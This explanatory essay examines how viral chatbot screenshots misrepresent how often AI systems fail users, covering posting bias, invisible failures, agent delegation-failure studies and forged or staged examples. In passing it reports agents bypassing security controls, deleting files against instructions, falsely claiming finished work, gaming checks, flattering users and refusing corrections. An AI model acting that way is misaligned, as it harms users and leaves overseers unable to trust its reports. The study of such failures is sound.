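# Viral screenshots and public outrage as evidence of how often chatbots fail their users

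## What is being sampled when a chatbot failure goes viral?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are two of its rivals. All of them sometimes go wrong, and users often post pictures of the results. Most of these posts sink without trace, but a few reach millions of people. A viral example is a chatbot or agent output that spread widely online, usually as a screenshot. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, such as editing files or sending email, as well as answering.)

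Many people know about chatbot failures mostly from viral examples. Someone might see a dozen in a year and use them to form an opinion about systems that handle billions of messages a day. That opinion may be right, but the dozen examples are a sample, and what anyone can learn from a sample depends on how the cases got into it.

### What counts as a failure against the user

People post several different kinds of things as "AI fails". The most worrying is a failure against the user, meaning an output or action that works against what the user wants or needs, for instance by deceiving them, harming them or overriding their instructions. If a user tells an agent to leave a folder alone, and the agent deletes it and then reports that it is intact, the agent has both overridden an instruction and deceived the user.

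An ordinary mistake is milder. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a study of real ChatGPT conversations, gives the example of a writer who asks for a 50-word summary and gets 100 words. In a refusal, the chatbot withholds an answer, as when someone asks for the plot of a violent film and it declines to describe it. A joke is output that the user wanted, as when someone asks for the worst possible advice for a first date and posts the result.

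Some failures are hard to classify. Potts and Sudhof place a business analysis with fabricated citations among conversations of "acceptable" quality, where the chatbot accomplished the task with manageable problems. A user who believes those citations are real and sends them to a client might not call that acceptable. A refusal can also work against an urgent need, as when a chatbot declines to discuss overdoses with someone who has just swallowed too many pills. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the output left the user worse off or only less well served than they had hoped. Motive is irrelevant to this test, since a false statement can deceive a reader whether or not the software has anything resembling an intention.

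Real failures are hard to identify from screenshots. The viewer often cannot see what the user asked for, so a joke the user requested can look like a failure. Some screenshots also show output that no AI produced.

### From the failure to its audience

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that it has saved her essay when it has not. Before a stranger hears of it, the student has to notice the failure, capture the exchange, usually with a screenshot, and post it publicly. Other people then have to spread it. A journalist may eventually write about it, or someone who maintains a database of AI incidents may add an entry. Most failures do not get through all of these steps, and some kinds stop much earlier than others.

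The user must first notice the failure, which favours failures that users can recognise. The student will discover the missing essay as soon as she looks for it. Someone who gets a wrong answer about tax law may never find out, because people tend to ask such questions when they do not know the answer. In 78% of the failures that Potts and Sudhof identified, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The user must then capture the failure, which favours whatever fits on one screen. A single absurd reply fits, but bad advice that builds up over forty messages does not, nor does a file that an agent quietly altered last week.

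Whether a failure gets posted depends as much on the person as on the failure. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit, covers posts of all kinds by 89,346 people. The median poster posted once, the average was 1.53 posts, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times. Around half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. Most contributors seem to have posted because something struck them as worth telling, not because they regularly record what they see. Dull failures probably seldom seem worth telling. People may also keep embarrassing failures to themselves, such as wrecking a friendship by following a chatbot's advice, because they don't want the story under their name.

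Then other people choose what to pass on, based on what they find funny or outrageous. Journalists and database editors come last, and they often find their cases among posts that have already spread. When they do, their records reflect every earlier filter as well as their own.

Selection bias is the error of treating cases as typical when some kinds had a far better chance than others of reaching the observer. Three more terms help to say exactly where the trouble lies:

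- The **failure rate** is the number of failures of a given kind divided by the number of interactions in which that failure could have happened.
- The **denominator** is that number of interactions. A count of failures without a denominator gives no rate.
- The **posting rate** is the share of failures of a given kind that someone posts publicly.

The number of posts about a failure is then the product of all three:

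posts = denominator × failure rate × posting rate

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot service handles a billion messages a day and has two faults. The first is spectacular and affects one message in ten million, or 100 a day. One in 20 affected users posts about it, which produces five posts a day. The second is a dull wrong answer that affects one message in a thousand, or a million a day. Only one in a million affected users posts about it, which produces one post a day. People online would see five times as many posts about the spectacular fault, although the dull one is 10,000 times as common.

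Even researchers who have all the conversations need to choose the denominator carefully. Potts and Sudhof began with 196,704 English-language transcripts from 2023 and 2024, mostly with GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They set aside 28,141 in which the chatbot refused at once, because there was no real exchange to analyse. Of the remaining 168,563, 29,640 (18%) failed to meet the user's goal, a much broader category than failure against the user. The rate falls to 15% if the refusals are included in the denominator but not counted as failures, and rises to 29% if they are counted as failures too. All three figures are correct, but they answer different questions, and anyone who sees one in a headline needs to know which question it answers.

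### How much people use chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the fullest public account of ChatGPT's traffic, estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Potts and Sudhof cite its count of 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times the 451 million a year earlier.

OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 Chinese news brief from DoNews that relays a Bloomberg story. The company had reported 900 million in February. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying in an interview that ChatGPT grew from one billion users to 1.2 billion in two months. Fry also put ChatGPT's search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's volume,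 but OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

ChatGPT also accounts for a shrinking share of chatbot use. Google's Gemini app has passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones because they include occasional users, so the Gemini and ChatGPT figures are not directly comparable. Rijo also cites estimates from the measurement company Comscore that ChatGPT's share of messages sent to seven assistants in the United States fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June. If that is about right, total American traffic across the seven is about double what ChatGPT alone receives. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error.

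The June 2025 count of 2.6 billion messages a day is therefore almost certainly too low for today. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or a little under four messages per user per day. At the same pace, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.5 billion messages a day, but the pace may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, which raises the average, while the arrival of new users lowers it. The older figure is safer for calculations, as long as one remembers that it errs on the low side.

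Almost all of these numbers come from the companies themselves. A second study titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that outsiders know what ChatGPT's users do almost entirely through the operator's aggregate reports. The public can collect screenshots of failures, but the company holds the denominators needed to turn them into rates, especially the narrower ones, such as how many people asked about medication last month or let an agent manage their email.

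The number of posts on the Reddit forum did not rise as the number of subscribers grew. Because chatbot messages multiplied over the same years, the share of conversations that ended up on the forum must have fallen. A steady supply of screenshots there therefore doesn't show that the number of failures held steady.

### One message in a million

A fault that appears in one ChatGPT message per million is very rare by most everyday standards. A person who sends four messages a day would wait nearly 700 years, on average, to see it.

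At 2.6 billion messages a day, a fault that affects one message in a million occurs 2,600 times a day. If one in 2,600 of the people affected posts a screenshot, a new one appears every day, each real and from a different user. A reader who saw them all would have excellent reason to think the fault exists, and would very likely conclude that it happens all the time. Yet a tester who sent ChatGPT a thousand ordinary messages would very probably never see it.

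The daily screenshot is equally consistent with other combinations of failure rate and posting rate. For example, the feed would look the same if the fault affected one message in a thousand and one in 2.6 million affected users posted a screenshot.

A fault that is rare across all messages can also be common in the situations where it can occur. The rate of one in a million counts every message, including requests for recipes and cover letters, where the fault could never have arisen. Suppose it can arise only when a user describes a particular medical emergency, and that one message in 100,000 does so. That is 26,000 messages a day, and all 2,600 faults fall among them, so the chatbot fails in one of every ten such messages. Users as a whole would still almost never see the fault, but ChatGPT would be dangerous for the people who most needed it to work.

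Potts and Sudhof calculate that if ChatGPT failed in only 1% of cases, it would still fail 26 million times a day at the June 2025 volume. Public complaints could account for only a small fraction of those failures, even on a very busy day.

### How often, and how badly

When a screenshot spreads, people tend to confuse how often deployed chatbots and agents fail their users with how much harm a failure does to the person affected. A genuine viral example is evidence that a behaviour has happened at least once in real use, but it is almost no evidence of how often it happens. It can be better evidence of the harm. If an agent has wiped out a customer's only copy of their accounts, the customer's loss is the same whether this happens to ten people a year or ten thousand.

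How often a fault occurs and how much harm it does need not be related. A fault that doubles the length of a summary could affect one in ten users and do little harm. One that gives dangerous medical advice in only one message in a million still reaches 2,600 people a day.

Selection bias can make chatbot failures look either more or less common than they are. It often exaggerates their frequency, since people often post strange and outrageous failures but almost never post competent answers. But where users do not notice a failure, or notice and keep quiet, the viral record will show too few cases, possibly none. Selection can also distort severity in either direction. Feeds favour the startling, which can make the typical failure look graver than it is, while some of the gravest failures happen to people who are too ill or too ashamed to post about them. Both dismissing every screenshot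 as a freak event and treating every screenshot as typical therefore depend on assumptions about how often failures are posted.

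## Which failures do people notice, post and share?

The evidence on how people notice, post and spread chatbot failures is uneven. Large collections of real conversations show how often users object to a bad answer, and forum archives show what they choose to post. Psychologists know a good deal about what makes political messages spread, but much less about posts about chatbots.

### Failures that users let pass

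Potts and Sudhof took their conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote, without their names. In a later version of the study, covering 100,000 of these conversations, 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning the user did not correct the chatbot, complain or repeat the request. The share was almost the same in the first version.

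AI models labelled the 100,000 conversations because there were too many for people to read closely. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. A model then used the tags to decide whether the chatbot had failed, whether the user had reacted, and the type of failure. Three types were by far the most common. In the "walkaway", the user stops writing without saying that the problem is unsolved. In the "silent mismatch", the chatbot answers a slightly different question from the one asked, plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it. In the "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false as if it were certain, and the user accepts it. The confidence trap comes closest to a failure against the user, because it leaves them with a false belief that they may act on.

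Users may notice an invisible failure without complaining about it in the transcript. Someone may see that the answer was useless and leave for a search engine. In the first version's sample, 63.5% of conversations consisted of one message and one reply, so the user never wrote again and could not have complained in the transcript. In conversations of several turns, the invisible share falls to 50% (54.7% in the first version), which is a better guide to what people let pass while they are still talking to the chatbot.

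The labels are also less reliable than the size of the sample suggests. Potts and Sudhof measure agreement between labellers with a kappa score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance. For the label "invisible failure", the score was 0.83 when the labellers worked from the tags, but 0.46 when they had only the transcript. For the walkaway, the most common type, it fell from 0.81 to 0.16. The overall share of invisible failures stayed similar when the method changed between versions, but the ranking of types changed. In the first version, the most common type was "the drift", in which the chatbot loses track of the user's goal, and the walkaway made up only about 6% of cases.

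The first version contains another hint that failures are easy to miss. Its two authors each read 100 transcripts alongside the model's labels and concluded that the model consistently caught problems they tended to overlook, even though they were researchers looking for failures. A user who wants a recipe or a cover letter is presumably less alert, although a model may also flag faults that no user would care about.

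All of these conversations are old, so Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern would persist by giving 2,000 single-message prompts from WildChat to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models. The 41.7% is far above the 18% in the study's first version, which used a different sample and labelling procedure. Such rates depend heavily on what the labeller counts as a failure. The vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies and could object to them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that newer models fail less often on the same requests, but it reveals almost nothing about whether people now catch more of the failures.

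Failures are easier to notice in some subjects than in others. Visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, where code that does not run is hard to miss and programmers can often tell what is wrong with it. Creative writing had more than its share of silent mismatches, perhaps because a story that doesn't follow the brief still reads like a story.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found a similar contrast in how users respond to answers in general. In 368,644 cases where a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it, users questioned or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often people catch errors, because it covers good answers as well as bad ones and misses anyone who checked elsewhere and said nothing. The scrutiny was concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the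 most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users challenged or checked at least 70% of the answers. Conversations this sceptical made up 14.0% of those about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing.

Biswas and Lin also show that chatbots often gave users little basis for judging an answer. The chatbots invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% of the saved answers contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small audit found that about a third of the phrases the software flagged were false alarms. Even so, answers that invoked an authority were many times more common than answers with a link.

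### What people bother to post

Users who notice a failure must still decide whether to post about it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compared what people post about agents with what experienced users say has happened to them. They collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit forums about agents, coding tools and language models. They were looking for "delegation failures", in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how it should do the job, for example by changing files outside the task or reporting work it never did. Many of these are failures against the user, but the category also includes mere waste, such as spending far too much on a simple job. The researchers excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, and general complaints that an agent was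 annoying.

The researchers drew up a first list of categories from 120 posts, had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and ended with 23 categories. A classifier based on GPT-5.1 then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of delegation failure in only 4,367 posts, or 2.7%. A comparison with human labels showed that 95% of its findings were correct on average across the categories, but it caught only about two-thirds of the failures present, so the true number is higher. The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of instances), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work (11.5%) and giving a false account of what it had done (10.3%).

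In July and August 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 people who used agents regularly, most of them software engineers or researchers. Participants first described from memory a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. They then read five short scenarios based on Reddit posts, one for each category of failure, and said whether they had experienced each kind.

How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to the share of raters who had experienced it, with a Spearman correlation of 0.031. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. For unaided recall, the correlation was −0.060. Only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific delegation failure, and their stories covered 14 of the 23 categories. When people read the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each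 category.

| Failure category | Share of failure instances on Reddit | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flattery or excessive apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Unwarranted confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
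| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The most striking case is flattery, which 81% of the people who rated it had experienced but none of the 73 participants mentioned from memory. On Reddit it was about as common as agents bypassing security controls (89 instances against 88), although far fewer raters had seen an agent do that. Leaks of private information came up nearly twice as often as flattery on Reddit, though only one of 14 raters had ever experienced one. Leaks get more attention because a leak is an event with a date and a victim, which makes a better story than an agent praising a mediocre plan for the hundredth time.

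Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so these numbers are imprecise. With 13 of 16 raters, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. The gap between flattery and leaks is too wide to be due to chance in sampling, but the order of categories in the middle of the table could easily change with another group. With only 23 categories to rank, the result would also fit a real correlation anywhere between roughly −0.4 and 0.4. Mittal and colleagues have therefore shown that Reddit gives no dependable ranking, but not that posts and experience are wholly unrelated. They say the same of their own data, which they used to discover kinds of failure rather than to estimate how common each kind is.

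The survey also doesn't give failure rates. It asked whether a failure had ever happened, so someone who experienced it once counts the same as someone who experiences it every day. It also misses failures that people didn't notice. Raters had experienced more of the categories they considered easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46). Five of the 17 raters reported agents bypassing security controls, but this may well happen more often than that number suggests.

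The failures people discuss also vary by forum. Forums for people who run models on their own computers had the most discussion of agents stuck in loops, perhaps because small home set-ups have this problem more often. People on the forum for Claude users were the most likely to discuss flattery and false reports. Someone who read only one of these forums would get a different idea of what usually goes wrong than someone who read only another.

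### The failures that people mind

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Failures they rated as more serious tended to be ones they rated as harder to notice (correlation −0.61). Bypassing a security control had an average severity of 4.24 and was among the failures that people expected to miss. An agent's mistake about which tools it had averaged 1.83. If these judgements are roughly right, public posts will underrepresent some of the failures that users would mind most. But participants were only reading scenarios, so their ratings don't show what people would notice in practice. A failure may also seem more serious partly because it is hard to notice.

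People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who only found it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the job, but still called the failure only slightly serious. Mittal and colleagues connect this to research on risk, which has found that people give a danger more weight when they have read about it than when they have experienced it. The difference may also arise because the participants with experience had mostly met mild cases. Either way, most people who see a viral example know the failure only from description, so they may judge it more harshly than regular users would.

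Familiarity probably also affects what people post. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* uses the word "postworthiness" for whatever makes people feel that something deserves a post, and cites earlier research in which novelty and strong emotion were the main drivers. Posts about everyday uses such as programming became a smaller share of the forum over the three years, although people were still using ChatGPT to program. Some had moved to specialised forums, and the rest no longer found it new enough to post about.

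The share of help requests saying that ChatGPT was not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025, while the share asking how to use it or requesting guidance fell from 61% to 26%. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* explains that users had learned what to expect and were now complaining when they didn't get it. The rise in complaints doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT got worse, because people can become more likely to post about a failure even if it isn't happening more often.

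Strong feeling had a clear effect on posting in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model to which some users had become attached. In the following week, the forum had about 700 posts a day, up from its usual 125. Of the 1,332 posts that complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations, at least 30.5% involved emotional support or companionship. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that such uses made up only about 1.8% of ChatGPT messages. These users were objecting more to a change of product than to any single reply, but their case shows how a small group with strong feelings can produce a large share of complaints. Those complaints may still have been serious, since a small group can suffer a large loss that usage figures alone would hide.

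### Screenshots and share links

For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or romantic partner. The screenshots came from Reddit posts of 2022 and 2023. In 26.78% of the conversations, an automatic filter gave at least one message a high score for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Chu and colleagues say the collection overrepresents extreme exchanges, because users chose which excerpts to post and often chose sensational ones. They also found that users usually introduced the harmful content and the chatbots then played along.

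Some users make conversations public through share links, which open a saved copy on the provider's own site. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, collected 142,808 conversations this way from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They suspect that this sample underrepresents failures, because people who share a whole conversation probably favour ones they consider appropriate or valuable. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 2.9% of the users' messages and 3.2% of the chatbots' replies as harmful, compared with 6.05% and 5.18% in WildChat, whose users had agreed in advance to the release of their conversations.

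One figure counts conversations and the other counts messages, and companion chatbots attract more sexual and violent role-play than general assistants do, so the gap between 26.78% and 3.2% doesn't show that screenshots are eight times as extreme. The direction of the difference still makes sense, because a screenshot suits a single startling line and a link suits a long answer that someone else might find useful.

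People also use share links for conversations in which the chatbot fell short. A language model that assessed the conversations in SHARECHAT judged that ChatGPT had fully met 83% of the users' aims and Perplexity 67%. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed answers slightly more often in SHARECHAT (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%). Some people may share a conversation because they won an argument in it or want others to see the chatbot's mistake in full. The two collections also cover different chatbots, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

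### What strangers pass on

Among the influences on whether people share a public post, psychologists have measured moral-emotional language particularly often. This means words that carry both a feeling and a moral judgement. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, gives "fight" and "war" as examples. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied messages about three polarising political issues and found about 20% more sharing for each such word.

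Later work has confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* combines a large new replication with a meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories. In the replication, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found 15% more sharing per word, while the figure across all the studies was 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. At 12% per word, a message with three such words would get about 40% more shares than an otherwise identical message with none (1.12³ ≈ 1.40).

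Figures like these could arise even if the words themselves don't lead people to share, for instance if angry messages tend to concern more important events. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes*, Brady and Van Bavel tested whether the words have an effect, using five experiments with 2,498 participants. Adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more inclined to share them. The experiments measured intentions to share, which people don't always act on.

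Likes and reposts can also encourage outrage. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) reviews research in which users who expressed outrage received more likes and reposts and went on to express more of it. Readers also tend to think these users are angrier than the users themselves report. Someone who posts a chatbot's rude reply with mild amusement may therefore look furious to strangers, some of whom will reply angrily.

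These findings help explain which posts have an advantage, but a 40% advantage is far too small to explain why one screenshot reaches millions of people and another reaches twelve. Luck must matter a great deal, and so must how many followers the early sharers have. The measurements also come from political messages, so applying them to posts about chatbots is an extrapolation.

There is less research on chatbots themselves, but it points in a similar direction. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examines how people on Chinese social media interacted with Comment Robert, a chatbot that joins discussions uninvited. Posts in which it became involved with social controversies, sensitive subjects or sex consistently drew more likes, reposts and comments than posts on other themes. Many of those posts did not concern failures, so the result is better evidence that these subjects attract attention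 than that mistakes do. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) reports that negative posts on Moltbook drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but Moltbook's members are AI agents, so this is weak evidence about people.

People share chatbot failures out of amusement as well as anger. Chu and colleagues studied replies to companion-chatbot screenshots with harmful content and found that the most prominent theme was humour and entertainment, which accounted for more than a quarter of the topics. People joked, made memes and praised the chatbot ironically. The same output might outrage parents and amuse regular users of the app, and both reactions would spread it.

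### Why the short answer wins

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a pasta sauce and it replies, "You are a waste of my time." Anyone who reads the screenshot understands within seconds what happened and why it is wrong, even if they know nothing about cooking or chatbots. The insult provokes emotion without a caption, and a journalist can fit the whole exchange in a headline.

Suppose a tenant spends half an hour discussing her lease with a chatbot. In its ninth reply, the chatbot tells her that her notice period is two months, although the lease she pasted in at the start sets it at three. The mistake could cost her a month's rent. To see it, a stranger would have to find the relevant clause in the lease, follow the conversation to the ninth reply and check that nothing in between had changed the question. Most people scrolling through a feed won't do that. The few who do will find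 it hard to share the mistake without an explanation, which each new reader then has to trust or check by repeating the work.

Length alone is a serious obstacle to sharing. The average chatbot reply in SHARECHAT is about 1,100 tokens, or perhaps 800 English words, which is much more than fits on a phone screen. The conversations in Chu and colleagues' screenshots had a median of five messages, counting both sides. A user with a long exchange has to cut it down to post it, which removes the context that a subtle error depends on.

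Agents make this worse. When an agent deletes the wrong file or reports a test it never ran, the evidence may lie in a log, an old version of a document and a cheerful final message that looks normal by itself. The final message is the easiest part to screenshot and the least informative. An agent that apologises 64 times in a row makes a much better post. Mittal and colleagues counted one Reddit user's description of this as a failure.

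### Two faults with ten posts each

In the earlier example, users posted the spectacular fault 50,000 times as often as the dull one. A more extreme made-up example shows how much of such a gap comes from users noticing a fault and how much from their deciding to post it. Suppose a chatbot has one billion conversations, and two things can go wrong in any of them. It can give a wrong answer that is easy to miss and that the user relies on, or it can suddenly turn hostile toward the user.

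| | Quiet wrong answer | Hostile outburst |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Failures per billion conversations | 100 million | 100 |
| Posting rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |
| Posts | 10 | 10 |

The wrong answers are a million times as common as the outbursts, but the two faults get the same number of posts.

The posting rate depends on how many users notice a failure and how many of those decide to post it. Suppose everyone notices an outburst and one user in five notices a wrong answer, which is close to the share of visible failures that Potts and Sudhof found. Then 20 million people know that the chatbot misled them, and ten of them post about it. Noticing explains only a factor of five in the million-fold gap, and the remaining factor of 200,000 comes from what people think is worth posting. The share of users who notice will differ for real faults, and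 some faults may be so well hidden that hardly anyone notices them. But when a fair number of users do notice, a gap this large has to come mainly from their decisions about what to post.

Sharing further widens the gap between how common a fault is and how common it looks. If ten posts about outbursts reach 100,000 people each, and ten posts about wrong answers reach 1,000 each, the public sees the outbursts a million times and the wrong answers 10,000 times. Outbursts then look 100 times as common as wrong answers, even though they are rarer.

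A company that judged its progress by what people post would be tempted to fix the wrong problem. Eliminating the outbursts would improve 100 conversations in a billion and remove half of the posts. Preventing 1% of wrong answers would improve a million of those billion conversations, but the expected number of posts about wrong answers would only fall from 10 to 9.9.

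## How many viral examples are fabricated or staged?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of viral chatbot examples are fabricated or staged. A study would need a representative sample of viral examples and a reliable way to check each one, and both are hard to get. Fact-checkers mostly look at posts that someone already doubts, so fakes are probably more common among those posts than among viral examples in general. AI companies could settle many cases by checking their logs, but they would be judging their own products.

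A fabricated example is an image or text presented as AI output that no AI produced. It is usually a forged screenshot, but a person can also write a post on a forum meant for AI agents and let readers assume an agent wrote it. A staged example is real output that someone obtained with a prompt, setting or earlier conversation that the viewer doesn't see. Other examples are harder to classify. Some users invent a question because they expect the chatbot to get it wrong, and sometimes thousands of people copy a prompt because it produces entertaining replies. In these cases, viewers may see the prompt but misunderstand why the user sent it.

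The earlier formula for the number of posts about a failure assumed that every post was genuine. With fabrication, it becomes:

posts = denominator × failure rate × posting rate + fabricated posts

People can forge screenshots of a failure that never happens. Suppose 100 screenshots show a chatbot telling users to stop taking their medication. If 99 are forged and one is real, this has happened at least once, but if all 100 are forged, they are no evidence that it ever has. Knowing the share of fakes among all viral screenshots wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases, because forgers presumably prefer some subjects to others.

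### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear with search results, to everyone in the United States. Within about a week, Quartz reported, users were sharing screenshots of weird and sometimes dangerous answers. Two of the most famous were real. One recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off (Roytburg, 2024, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*). The other recommended eating rocks. Google acknowledged both errors and traced the glue advice to a discussion forum and the rock advice to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

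Google also said that "a very large number of faked screenshots" had circulated. Some were obvious jokes. Others appeared to show dangerous answers about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, which Google said AI Overviews had never given. Google reported how often AI Overviews broke its content policies but not how many screenshots were faked, so the fakes could be most of the screenshots or a small part of them.

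Google had an interest in calling screenshots fake, and it published no evidence about any particular image. Its account is still fairly credible, because Google admitted in the same statement to embarrassing errors that it could not plausibly deny. But outsiders had little chance of confirming the rest. Google encouraged people to repeat the searches, but it had already been removing bad answers and changing the system, so a search that didn't reproduce the bad answer could mean either that the screenshot was forged or that Google had fixed the fault.

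Some journalists reported a disputed example as fact. Quartz reported that AI Overviews had suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. A few paragraphs later, the article quoted Google's statement that the depression answers never appeared, but didn't connect it to the earlier example. If Google was right, readers who stopped before that point would have believed a fabricated answer was real.

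The answer about eating rocks was real, but the question was very unusual. Google said that practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and pointed to its public search-trend data. It said it had also seen new, nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Viewers can read the question in such a screenshot, but they can't tell from it that hardly anyone would ever ask it.

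An invented question can still expose a weakness that affects ordinary questions. A system that treats satire as fact when someone asks about rocks might do the same when someone asks about a diet. Google seems to have accepted this, since it restricted the use of satire and forum posts rather than only blocking the viral questions.

The publicity about Google's advice to put glue on pizza then led more people to ask about it, and the news coverage became a source for the same advice. Roytburg describes a report by the technology site The Verge that asking Google how much glue to put on pizza still produced the advice in June 2024, this time with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original error. Reporters at Fortune tried similar searches and got no AI Overview.

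Users still invent questions to catch chatbots out. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter "e" in a word and then defends its answer to an absurd degree. People who ask this can usually count the letters themselves, so the user probably wanted to see what would happen. The miscount is harmless, but the refusal to accept a correction is more worrying because it could also happen to someone with a real problem. A video about spelling can't show whether it does.

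### A forged message from Claude

In January 2026, a viral post on X included a message saying that Anthropic had banned a Claude user and reported them to the authorities. Anthropic denied this, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real*.

Anthropic had a reason to deny the story whether or not it was true. However, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If the company routinely sent such a message, many people would have received it, and some would surely have come forward. This argument is weaker if Anthropic sent the message only rarely.

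The high number of bans also explains why people might have believed the forgery. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and at least some bans are mistakes. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. The notice cited policy violations but didn't specify which terms Belo had broken. Belo later regained access, and the suspension was found to be a false positive.

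Someone who believed the forged message was wrong about the authorities but right that Claude users can lose their accounts without a clear explanation. Exposing a forgery about a real problem can also mislead people, because they may conclude that the problem was invented too.

Forgeries can also make a real event look fake. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released some of the internal source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. An image resembling a Claude blog post then circulated on X and made the leak look like an April Fools' prank. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) could not find the source of the image, which appeared to be fake. When asked, Anthropic confirmed that the leak was real and due to human error. This statement is more credible than most corporate denials because the prank story would have embarrassed the company less.

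### Grok's apology and its opposite

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X where it answers users in public. In late December 2025, users got it to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. The account then posted, "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025", and called the incident a failure in safeguards. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) reported that a user had requested this text and that xAI itself had said nothing for days.

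The account also posted a refusal to apologize. "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off," it told the "Dear Community", and signed off "Unapologetically, Grok". *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, another Ars Technica article, found that a user had asked Grok to "issue a defiant non-apology" earlier in the same thread.

Either post alone would look like an official position in a screenshot, but together they show that the chatbot produced whichever attitude the user requested. The users were not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, since their prompts were public in the thread. A post like this becomes a staged example when somebody copies the reply and leaves out the request, which a journalist can do as easily as a prankster.

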